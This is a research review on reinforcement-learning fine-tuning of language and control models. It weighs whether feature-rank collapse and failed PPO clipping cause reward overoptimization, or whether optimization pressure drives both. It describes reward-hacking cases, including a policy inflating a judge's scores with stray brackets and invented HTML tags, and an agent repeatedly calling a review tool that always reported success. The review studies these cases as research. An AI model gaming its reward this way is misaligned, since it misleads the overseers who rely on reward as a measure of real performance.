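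The approximate rank of the policy's features declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight control tasks. The last hidden layer's pre-activations (the values entering its activation function) grew in all of them. Extra epochs sped up both trends. In three games and with three of the four robots, performance eventually collapsed along with the rank. Agents trained with the standard 4 epochs also collapsed on the game Phoenix when training ran to 200 million steps, so extra epochs only made collapse happen sooner. The value network did not cause the collapse on Phoenix, because its rank was still high when the policy failed.

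Clipping failed at about the same time. Near collapse, the ratios that had fallen below 1 − ε went far below it. On the robots, some ratios approached zero or infinity, so Moalla and colleagues had to limit them to between 10⁻¹² and 10¹² to compute averages. While rank was high, the most extreme ratios in each run had no significant correlation with the state of the features at that moment. In Atari, the ratios became much more extreme once the rank reached single digits. The policy could no longer improve much on each new batch, and its capacity loss rose sharply, which helps explain why the agents never recovered.

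After a collapse, the network almost stopped changing, so the ratios returned to the permitted range. The clipping statistics alone would then show nothing wrong.

These results show that rank collapse and failed clipping occur together, but not which comes first. A very large policy change could itself make units inactive and lower the rank. Moalla and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which each problem makes the other worse, and they limit their causal claim mainly to the period around collapse. They still argue for acting earlier, because the features deteriorate long before they collapse.

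### Why collinear features defeat clipping

A toy case from the same paper isolates the effect of the features. All but one unit in the last hidden layer are dead, so every state has a one-dimensional feature. Let that feature be 1 in state x and 2 in state y. The output layer has one weight per action, θ₁ and θ₂, and the policy picks action 1 in state s with probability

π(1|s) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂)φ(s))),

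where φ(s) is the feature. The weights start equal, so both actions have probability 0.5 in both states. Action 1 has a positive advantage in both, and the clip limit is 1.2.

Updates on x continue until π(1|x) reaches 0.6, which requires θ₁ − θ₂ = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The odds of action 1 in x are then 1.5 to 1. Because y's feature is twice as large, the odds in y are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, so π(1|y) is about 0.69 and the ratio is 1.38. Clipping stopped y's own updates when π(1|y) reached 0.6, but π(1|x) was then only 0.55, and further updates on x kept raising π(1|y).

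If x and y activated different units, with features (1, 0) and (0, 2), updates on x would change only the weights attached to the first unit. The probability in y would stay at 0.5 until y's own updates moved it, and both states would stop at 0.6. If the single feature had opposite signs in the two states, an update that raised the probability of action 1 in x would lower it in y. Moalla and colleagues also simulated this case and found that the two states' updates worked against each other.

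A probability of 0.5 can at most double, but it can fall by any factor. Suppose action 1 has a negative advantage in x, updates in x stop when its probability reaches 0.4, and y's feature is five times as large as x's. The odds of action 1 in y then fall to (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13 to 1. Its probability in y is therefore about 0.12 and the ratio is 0.23, far below the limit of 0.8.

The same reasoning extends to an output layer of any size. For the weights in that layer, the dot product between the gradients of log π(a|x) and log π(b|y) is

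[φ(x)·φ(y)] × [(e_a − π(x))·(e_b − π(y))],

where π(x) is the vector of action probabilities in x, and e_a is a vector with 1 in position a and 0 elsewhere. The dot product measures how much a small step on one sample changes the log probability of the other. When the features are orthogonal, the first bracket is zero and the output layer carries nothing across. When all features point the same way, the first bracket is large for every pair of inputs, and only the second bracket can prevent interference.

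Real networks also update their earlier layers, which this calculation leaves out. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) examines gradients with respect to all parameters, using batches of 64 inputs. In three networks that had lost plasticity in quite different ways, the matrix of gradient dot products between inputs was close to low-rank. This supports a link between lost plasticity and shared gradients, but the networks were not PPO policies.

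Interference can also compound. In deep RL, churn means changes in a network's outputs on inputs outside the current batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a cycle in which churn in the policy and churn in the value function feed each other and bias later updates. Reducing churn improved learning in a range of environments.

### Proximal Feature Optimization

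If collapsing features break the trust region, then protecting the features should repair it. Moalla and colleagues tested this with Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

L_PFO = E[Σₜ ‖φ_θ(sₜ) − φ_old(sₜ)‖²].

Here φ is the vector of pre-activations in the last hidden layer, θ denotes the network in training, and "old" denotes the network that collected the batch. The penalty limits how far the features move in one round, as clipping is meant to do for the action probabilities. It acts on pre-activations because a dead unit passes no gradient back from its output. The researchers set its weight to the power of ten that made the penalty roughly as large as PPO's own objective, and did no further tuning.

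They tested PFO where collapse was worst, with 15 runs per condition. PFO raised feature rank, reduced the number of dead units, lowered capacity loss and brought the ratios much closer to the clip range. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, performance no longer collapsed in any run. Of the interventions they tried, PFO gave the most consistent improvements.

This is the best evidence for the first part of the causal view, but it does not isolate the effect of rank. A penalty on feature movement also restricts the policy directly, because the action probabilities depend on those features. The ratios would probably shrink even if rank had no effect on clipping. A cleaner test would raise the rank without shrinking each round's policy change.

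The other interventions gave mixed results. When the policy and value function shared all layers except the last, the highest feature ranks in Phoenix and NameThisGame fell, but so did the number of runs with extremely low rank. The ratios and the better scores both improved. High rank was apparently unnecessary as long as rank did not collapse completely. On Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, sharing layers caused complete collapse. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when 90% of the rewards were hidden at random.

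They also reset the Adam optimizer's running averages after each batch, or made those averages discount old gradients faster. In Atari, both changes raised feature rank and reduced the excess ratios, but neither was enough to prevent performance collapse. So raising average rank and reducing excess ratios does not guarantee a stable policy, even in the setting where the evidence for the causal view is strongest.

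### Spillover between prompts in language models

The closest language-model evidence comes from Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, using RLVR on about 40,000 mathematics problems. To see how updates affected other problems, they kept a set of probe answers, four per training prompt, that the model had written before RL began. For a small learning rate η, an update on prompt x and answer y changes the log probability of a probe answer y′ to prompt x′ by approximately

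η · A(x, y) · [∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)].

The bracket is the same kind of gradient dot product as in the toy case, but taken over all the model's weights. Calculating it for every pair would take too much compute, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the resulting changes in log probability instead.

As training went on, these changes grew and correct probe answers became less likely. The model's average accuracy rose, but pass@256 fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. Ratios outside the clip range stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on the probe answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that clipping has little influence outside the batch, and they cite Moalla's work in connection with this failure.

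One of their examples shows how a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others. The Qwen models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at the start, and the models used it more and more during RL. They also used it more on Minerva, a test set where code had been more accurate, and their performance on the problems suited to code dropped.

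Nguyen and colleagues infer from the growing changes that the model distinguishes poorly between problems. This would be consistent with feature collapse, but they did not measure feature rank. The changes could also grow because all the probe answers come from the model before RL, and the policy gives them less probability as it moves away from that model. The gradient of a log probability tends to be larger for an unlikely token than for a near-certain one, so the dot products between gradients can grow even if the angles between them stay the same. Sampling new probe answers from the current policy would help separate the two explanations.

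Their remedy reduced spillover without acting on the features directly. It trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and penalizes the model for giving low probability to the original model's answers. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, standard GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 6.97% to 14.13% but cut its pass@1024 from 67.57% to 58.60%. With the remedy, accuracy reached 14.62% and pass@1024 reached 72.0%. In the runs where the researchers tracked training dynamics, the remedy also reduced changes to probe answers and clip violations on those answers. These results support a link between spillover and lost output diversity, but they aren't evidence about reward hacking, because the reward was correctness and accuracy went up.

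Prompts can interfere with each other without collapse. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines this interference as a conflict between gradients under shared parameters, so that a step that improves success on one prompt lowers it on another. The paper shows that training for pass@k can make this worse by giving certain prompts more weight. Some spillover between prompts is also the purpose of fine-tuning, since a model that learns to check its arithmetic on one problem should do so on the next.

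Clipping can also fail in language models because a token's probability ratio is a poor measure of how much probability has moved, as Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is about 0.81, which is inside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, although 19% of the total probability has gone to other tokens. If a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the total has moved. In their experiments, limiting the estimated change in the whole distribution made training more stable and more effective. This problem would exist even in a model with healthy features, so evidence that clipping has failed in a language model is not evidence of representational collapse.

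### From a failed trust region to reward hacking

The last step of the argument has some experimental support from image generation. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, studied models that turn random noise into a picture in several steps, with each step treated as an action. For these models the logarithm of the ratio averages

−‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²dt),

where Δμ is the change in the step's predicted mean, σ sets the noise level and dt is the step size. This is always negative when the policy has changed, so ratios rarely reach the upper clip limit. Updates that reinforce high-scoring images go almost unchecked. The researchers shifted and rescaled the log ratios so that clipping worked in both directions, and evened out the gradients across steps.

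Their results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium show clear overoptimization. When they trained it to write legible text in images, with no KL penalty, standard training raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.94, but the average of three image-quality scores fell to 0.88 of its starting level. The repaired method raised text accuracy to 0.93 and kept quality at 0.99 of its starting level. When the proxy was a test of object counts, colours and positions, quality fell to 0.84 with standard training and 0.89 with the repaired method. When the proxy was a model of human preferences, the quality scores rose with both methods, although standard training produced distorted bodies and nearly identical faces.

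Better control of policy updates can reduce hacking at about the same proxy reward. But the repair also changed the size of the gradients, and the two methods used different learning rates and clip ranges, so working clips may not explain all of the improvement. Correcting the average log ratio alone made the quality decline much smaller. Wang and colleagues concede that no such repair can remove hacking that comes from the reward model's own flaws. Most importantly for the causal view, clipping failed here because of how the ratio behaves in image generators, and their explanation does not involve feature collapse.

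A working trust region does not prevent overoptimization either. Clipping limits policy change within each round of training, but the next round starts where the last one ended. If each round can raise an answer's probability by a factor of 1.2, ten rounds can raise it about sixfold. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, distance from the initial policy grew smoothly, and the gold reward still peaked and then declined. For the causal view to hold, collapse only has to speed up this process, but supporters would then have to show that overoptimization comes earlier or goes further than ordinary policy movement would explain. The legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward* also fits the causal view poorly, since accuracy fell sharply while the KL was still below 0.01.

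The PPO experiments also did not show that a failed trust region leads to reward hacking; that is an inference from their results. Overoptimization requires a rising proxy reward, but the agents' training reward fell when their features collapsed and they chose actions with the same probabilities in every state. The agents had small networks without normalization layers and trained on essentially the true reward, so the experiments had little chance of showing how collapse could lead to hacking.

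Partial collapse is the most plausible way to fill the gap. A policy that has trouble telling prompts apart can still learn habits that apply to nearly all of them, such as writing longer answers or adopting a confident tone. If the reward model scores these habits highly, the proxy reward can rise while the policy loses the distinctions it needs for good answers. Spillover would then help spread a habit from the prompts where it first earned reward to the others. Nguyen's example of ordinary-language reasoning shows that a habit can spread this way, but it doesn't show that low feature rank causes the spread.

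Overoptimization could instead cause collapse. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which a model learned to make slides by calling software tools. A tool for reviewing the slides always reported success, and each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01. The average reward rose from about −1 toward zero during training, while the model came to call only the review tool. The paper describes the reward hacking as driving the collapse to a single tool. This collapse is a loss of output diversity, and the model's features may or may not have changed. Still, once a policy has found an exploit that works on every prompt, the reward does little to keep its behaviour varied. A correlation between collapse and hacking would look much the same whichever caused the other.

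### A proposed route through low entropy

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose a causal chain that ends in reward hacking, but it starts from output entropy rather than feature rank. They argue that cautious training on preference data leaves a policy with low entropy. Its answers then fall outside the range of the reward model's data, where the reward model is unreliable, and later RL exploits the errors faster.

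They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO has its own coefficient β, and a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each policy with RL against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. Both DPO and the reward models used preference data from UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated answers. The RL prompts were school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and accuracy on these problems served as the true reward.

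To measure hacking, Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by the size of its initial value and subtract the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy. They call the difference the Goodhart gap. Hacking damage is the area under the curve of this gap, counting only the periods when the gap is positive.

| | β = 0.310 | β = 1.000 | β = 2.379 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking damage | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |
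| Disagreement among reward models | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| Fall in entropy during RL | about 0.004 | near 0 | about −0.0025 |

Damage rises with β, which is the paradox the title refers to. But three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The researchers also fit a power law to the three points, but it has three free constants and so passes through them exactly. They acknowledge that this perfect fit is not strong evidence for the formula.

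The experiment varied only β and measured entropy, distance from the reward model's data and disagreement among the reward models, so it cannot establish that any of these causes the next. Because β also set the strength of the KL-style penalty during RL, even the comparison between cautious and less cautious preference training mixes two changes.

The measurements do not fit the proposed chain well. Entropy after DPO was about 0.81 to 0.82 for all three policies, and it rose slightly during RL for the most cautious one. That policy's answers were also closer to the reward model's training data than those of the least cautious policy, with a cosine distance of about 0.163 against 0.175. Sahoo and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that low diversity and reward-model disagreement interact, yet they still conclude that low entropy pushes answers away from the data. They also state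 in a proposition that entropy cannot rise with β, but in the appendix they derive that it cannot fall.

The hacking measure is fragile too. The Goodhart gap was negative for most of training, which means that the scaled true reward was above the scaled proxy. Sahoo and colleagues interpret a negative gap as the proxy overestimating performance, which is the opposite of what their definition implies. In the least cautious run, the gap reached about −3 million, probably as an artefact of the scaling. The formula adds about 10⁻⁷ to the initial reward before dividing by it, so a batch whose accuracy rose from zero to 36% would produce a value of this size. The paper raises a reasonable hypothesis about preference training, but it gives little evidence that low entropy leads to hacking and none that low feature rank does.

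### What would test the view

If collapse causes overoptimization, feature rank should fall before the true reward does. Testing this requires frequent checkpoints, a fixed set of prompts and a measurement of the true reward at each checkpoint. An early fall in rank would not prove causation, because strong optimization might affect the features first and the answers later. It would be more informative if the true reward fell while rank held steady, since that would show that overoptimization can occur without collapse.

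Restoring rank should also reduce hacking at equal KL. Holding KL equal matters because almost anything that slows the policy down will delay hacking. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL. If an intervention on the features raised the gold reward at a given KL, a shorter distance from the initial policy would not explain the gain. Penalizing energy loss, a change in the size of activations at a model's last layer, comes close to this test but does not target rank.

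The opposite experiment, compressing a policy's features before RL, would be just as useful. Researchers could check that the compressed policy's initial answers are about as good as before, then train it alongside an untouched copy. If collapse causes overoptimization, the compressed policy should show more spillover on fresh answers to held-out prompts, more ratios outside the clip range there, and an earlier peak in true reward at the same KL. If it showed more spillover but did not hack the reward any faster, collapse would weaken control of the policy without causing overoptimization.

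## The view that optimization pressure produces both

Collapse and overoptimization could also rise together without either causing the other. On this view, training hard on an imperfect reward both concentrates the policy on the few answers that score best and finds answers that the reward scores too highly. A longer or more aggressive run does more of both, so a model with collapsed representations will often also hack its reward. Preventing the collapse would not stop the hacking, because the reward's errors would still be there.

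No single paper states this view in full. Its parts come from a proof about the best possible policy, experiments that select answers without training, and work on sharp peaks in the reward. Most of this material concerns output diversity rather than feature rank, so the argument has a gap.

### The best policy without a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the plain RL objective. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability of answer y and r(y) its reward. The expected reward,

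Σ π(y) r(y),

is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It reaches the largest only if all the probability lies on top-scoring answers. If one answer beats all the others, the best policy gives that answer every time and has zero entropy. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

The proof applies even to a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. The policy that maximizes such a reward would still repeat one answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat distribution collapse as distinct from errors in the reward, although they note that reward hacking can make it worse.

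A KL penalty changes the optimum. To find the new optimum, the policy that maximizes E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it in turns the objective into β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π*. The best policy therefore keeps every answer that the reference model could give, but multiplies its probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

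A made-up case with three answers shows how this formula can produce both narrowing and overoptimization. Answer A has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1.0 each. Answer B has a proxy reward of 1.1 but a true reward of only 0.9, and answer C gets zero from both.

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
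| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Average true reward | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward rises, the true reward rises and then falls, and entropy drops to zero. The example has no network or features. If B's proxy reward were 0.9, entropy would still fall to zero, but the policy would converge to A and the true reward would never decline.

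Researchers saw the narrowing long before current RL fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues list reports, going back to 2017, that RL produced less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. A study by Kirk and colleagues (2024) is among those usually cited for a loss of response diversity after RLHF.

The result does not extend directly to representational collapse, because a policy with a single answer to each prompt can still have rich features. If hard optimization shrinks features, how much they shrink should depend on which responses the reward scores highly. A reward with one exploit that works on every prompt should shrink them most, because the policy can then score well without distinguishing between prompts.

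### Why equally good answers disappear

In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns about the same reward. A policy that spreads its probability over a thousand correct answers therefore scores about as well as one that repeats a single correct answer, and the proof above gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that gradient ascent breaks these ties. They analyse a policy that picks directly among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. For outcomes i and j,

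d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the likelier one gets the bigger push, which makes it likelier still. Suppose two correct answers start at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong one at 0.5. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the first correct answer is about 4.8 times as likely as the second, up from 1.5 times. At 99.9%, it is almost 13 times as likely.

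In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train an agent to move through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. The policy put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. They then divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the sampled group, so that outcomes no longer gained from being common. With this change, the policy covered all four regions, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The training reward and the true reward were the same in this experiment, so reward hacking did not cause the narrowing.

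Sinha and colleagues prove collapse only for the plain expected reward, although they describe it as inevitable whatever the regularization. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, instead attribute the loss of diversity to the gap between real updates and an ideal one. The ideal update maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the diversity of correct answers. Real updates fall short of this ideal partly because they use a limited number of samples.

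Sampling noise can reduce a policy's diversity even when the reward favours no answer over another. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time, and both always earn the same reward. A batch will usually contain more of one answer by chance, and training on it might move the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Each answer is equally likely to gain, so the average change in its probability is zero, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in either case. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, provided that entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. A narrower policy therefore isn't always a sign that training has strongly optimized the reward.

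### Overoptimization without training

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Gao and colleagues still found that the gold reward of the selected answers rises and then falls as n grows.

Selection moves the distribution of answers by an amount that depends only on n. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be the share of the model's probability that lies below a given answer. If there are no ties, best-of-n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, or log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives

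KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL is 0.64 for the best of 4 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd).

This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the later part of the curve was a prediction.

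One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored well on both. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

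Best-of-n can cause overoptimization without changing the model's features for any given text, so representational collapse is not necessary for overoptimization. Errors in the reward and enough selection are sufficient. The selected answers are less varied than the model's ordinary answers, so a feature rank computed on them could be lower even though the network is the same. Studies of collapse should therefore compute rank on a fixed set of texts.

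Collapse could still contribute to reward hacking even though it isn't necessary for it. RL can move a policy much further than best-of-n selection can. Best-of-n would need about e⁵¹ samples to reach a KL of 50, so we can't use it to study what happens at that distance, where changes to the weights might add a second source of hacking.

A comparison at equal proxy reward is more informative. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. At equal proxy reward, the methods' gold rewards were much more alike. RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked higher. If changes to the policy's features had added a lot of hacking in these runs, we would expect RL to do clearly worse than best-of-n. The similarity is only weak evidence against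 the causal view, because Gao and colleagues did not measure features, and these policies may never have collapsed.

If the proxy's errors drive the decline, then correcting them should help regardless of the state of the policy's features. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of training a new reward model on fresh labels at regular intervals. If k rounds of RL each cover an equal share of the distance d, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of β·d·log k, where β is the constant from the RL curve. Four rounds would add about 1.39βd. The estimate assumes that the fitted constants stay the same in each round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate.

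### Sharp peaks in the reward

Some answers earn a high proxy reward although very similar answers do not. For example, a judge model might give full marks to a wrong answer only when it has a certain odd format. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often means moving toward these sharp peaks in the reward, and that training can avoid them.

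Their theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(gap), where the gap is the difference in reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly a reward predicts these preferences. Suppose that the true rewards of any two answers within a distance δ of each other differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two answers sampled from the policy lie within δ but have proxy rewards more than K apart, with K greater than Lδ. The proxy's loss then exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

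2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

If Lδ is 0.5 and K is 3, people would prefer the better of two such answers at most 62% of the time, while the proxy predicts more than 95%. If one pair in ten is like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

The other half of the theory connects these pairs to the policy's weights. At a flat maximum, small changes to the weights barely lower the proxy reward. These changes also shift the policy's answers slightly, so answers near its usual ones must score about as well, and steep pairs become rare. A penalty on the size of the gradient steers training toward flat maxima.

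The proof assumes continuous actions, a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to a mean action, and a smooth proxy reward. Language models choose discrete tokens, so we would also need a measure of distance between answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest distance in meaning, but concede that in mathematics the true reward might not be smooth under any such measure, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. They also acknowledge that the proxy can be wrong where it is flat. For example, if a reward model favours length on every prompt, padding could lead to a broad plateau rather than a sharp peak, and this method would not help.

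#### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained policies with GRPO and a KL penalty, but reset the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals, a technique other researchers had introduced for long training runs. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm spiked after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, as did the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers and sharpness, measured as the largest drop in proxy reward across 32 random changes to the weights.

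The resets mostly improved the final policies. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets seem to do more than weaken the KL penalty. By the formula for π*, the best policy after one interval is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). With that policy as the new reference, the best policy after a second interval is proportional to π_ref·exp(2r/β), the same policy that halving β from the start would give. But when Ackermann and colleagues tried lower values of β on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, none matched the resets. Lowering β in stages helped noticeably but also fell short. The path that training takes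 therefore seems to matter, as well as the optimum.

#### Penalizing the gradient

They then dropped the KL penalty and penalized the squared gradient norm directly. They estimated the penalty's effect by taking a small trial step along the gradient, computing the gradient again, and comparing the two gradients.

The clearest reward hacking occurred on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 using the correct solution as a reference. Without regularization, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to inflate its scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The scores rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient norm began to rise around when the hacking started.

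The next table compares the methods on Qwen 2.5 models. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions. Its figures are win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The GSM8K figures are accuracy on test problems.

| Task and policy size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
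| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K with model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K with answer check, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K with answer check, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems before RL, so unregularized training against the judge destroyed nearly all of its measured ability. The gradient penalty gave the best result in every row. Some of its lead over the KL penalty may come from hyperparameter choices, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty's strength on the mathematics tasks and used a higher learning rate for the gradient-penalty runs.

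In the summarization task, a strong gradient penalty reduced the reward model's loss on the policy's answers to below its starting value. The policy had moved away from the answers that the reward model was trained on, yet the reward model scored the new answers more accurately. Distance from the initial policy therefore can't be the only factor that determines how inaccurate a proxy becomes.

One result could also support the causal view. Ackermann and colleagues tested MATH, a harder set of problems with automatically checked answers, and grouped the questions by the original model's accuracy. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of unregularized training, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. They interpret the decline as a form of reward hacking in which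 the policy concentrates on easy questions, but harmful spillover from easy prompts to hard ones would produce the same pattern.

Sharpness is a plausible common cause, since Klein and colleagues' survey also lists sharp loss surfaces among the mechanisms of plasticity loss in deep RL. But a small gradient doesn't always mean a healthy policy, because a language model can also shrink its gradient by becoming more certain. If a policy chooses between two answers and gives the first with probability p, the slope of its expected reward is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. The slope is 0.25 times that difference at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 times at p = 0.99. In Grieco and colleagues' simulated robots, by contrast, gradients grew as the policies narrowed. To support the common-cause view, an experiment would need to show that gradient regularization both reduces hacking and preserves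 output diversity or feature rank.

### Entropy and reward

If the same pressure raises the reward and narrows the policy, the two should follow a regular relationship during training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, looked for one in eleven open models from four families, trained with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell almost immediately and kept falling toward zero, while performance on validation problems rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the full run, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The curve

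R = −a·e^H + b

fitted the results well, where R is validation performance, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Performance can't exceed b − a on this curve, because entropy can't go below zero. For a model that starts with an entropy of 0.3, a 73% drop brings it 76% of the way to that limit, in line with the reported average.

The formula suggests that a model gains reward by losing entropy, and stops improving when it has no entropy left to lose. Work from 2026 changes this interpretation in two ways.

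First, much of the fall in entropy may simply reflect higher accuracy. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of a policy's answers to a prompt into

H = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋,

where ρ is accuracy, H₊ and H₋ are the entropies within the correct and incorrect answers, and h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, which is at most 0.69. In their experiments, H₋ was usually several times H₊, since there are many more ways to be wrong. Suppose H₊ is 20 and H₋ is 60. If accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the total falls from about 48.6 to 32.6 even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Huang and colleagues say that this partly explains the relation that Cui and colleagues found, but that it can't explain falls in pass@k, which require a real loss among the correct answers.

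They also designed a penalty that protects only this second kind of diversity. For each correct answer, it compares the answer's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference model, and penalizes the policy only when this ratio differs from the average for correct answers. The policy can therefore make all correct answers more likely without penalty. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty while allowing higher accuracy.

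Second, a model can keep improving without losing entropy. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate how reinforcing a single token changes the entropy of the next-token distribution. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, reinforcing the common token lowers entropy slightly, while reinforcing the rare one raises it by nine times as much. The model samples the common token nine times as often, so the two effects cancel if reward doesn't depend on which token it chose. Entropy therefore falls on average only when higher reward tends to go to tokens that were already likely.

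The net effect is small compared with the opposing effects that produce it, so a small correction can reverse it. When entropy drops below a target, STARE gives extra weight to rare tokens in successful answers. Luo and colleagues used it to keep entropy near the target for over 5,000 steps in models with 7 billion parameters and over 1,500 steps in models with 14 and 32 billion. Average accuracy on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems was 4% to 8% higher than with competing methods. Cui and colleagues' techniques for slowing the loss of entropy produced average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for one with 32 billion, according to the *Recipe* guide for verl, an open-source RL library.

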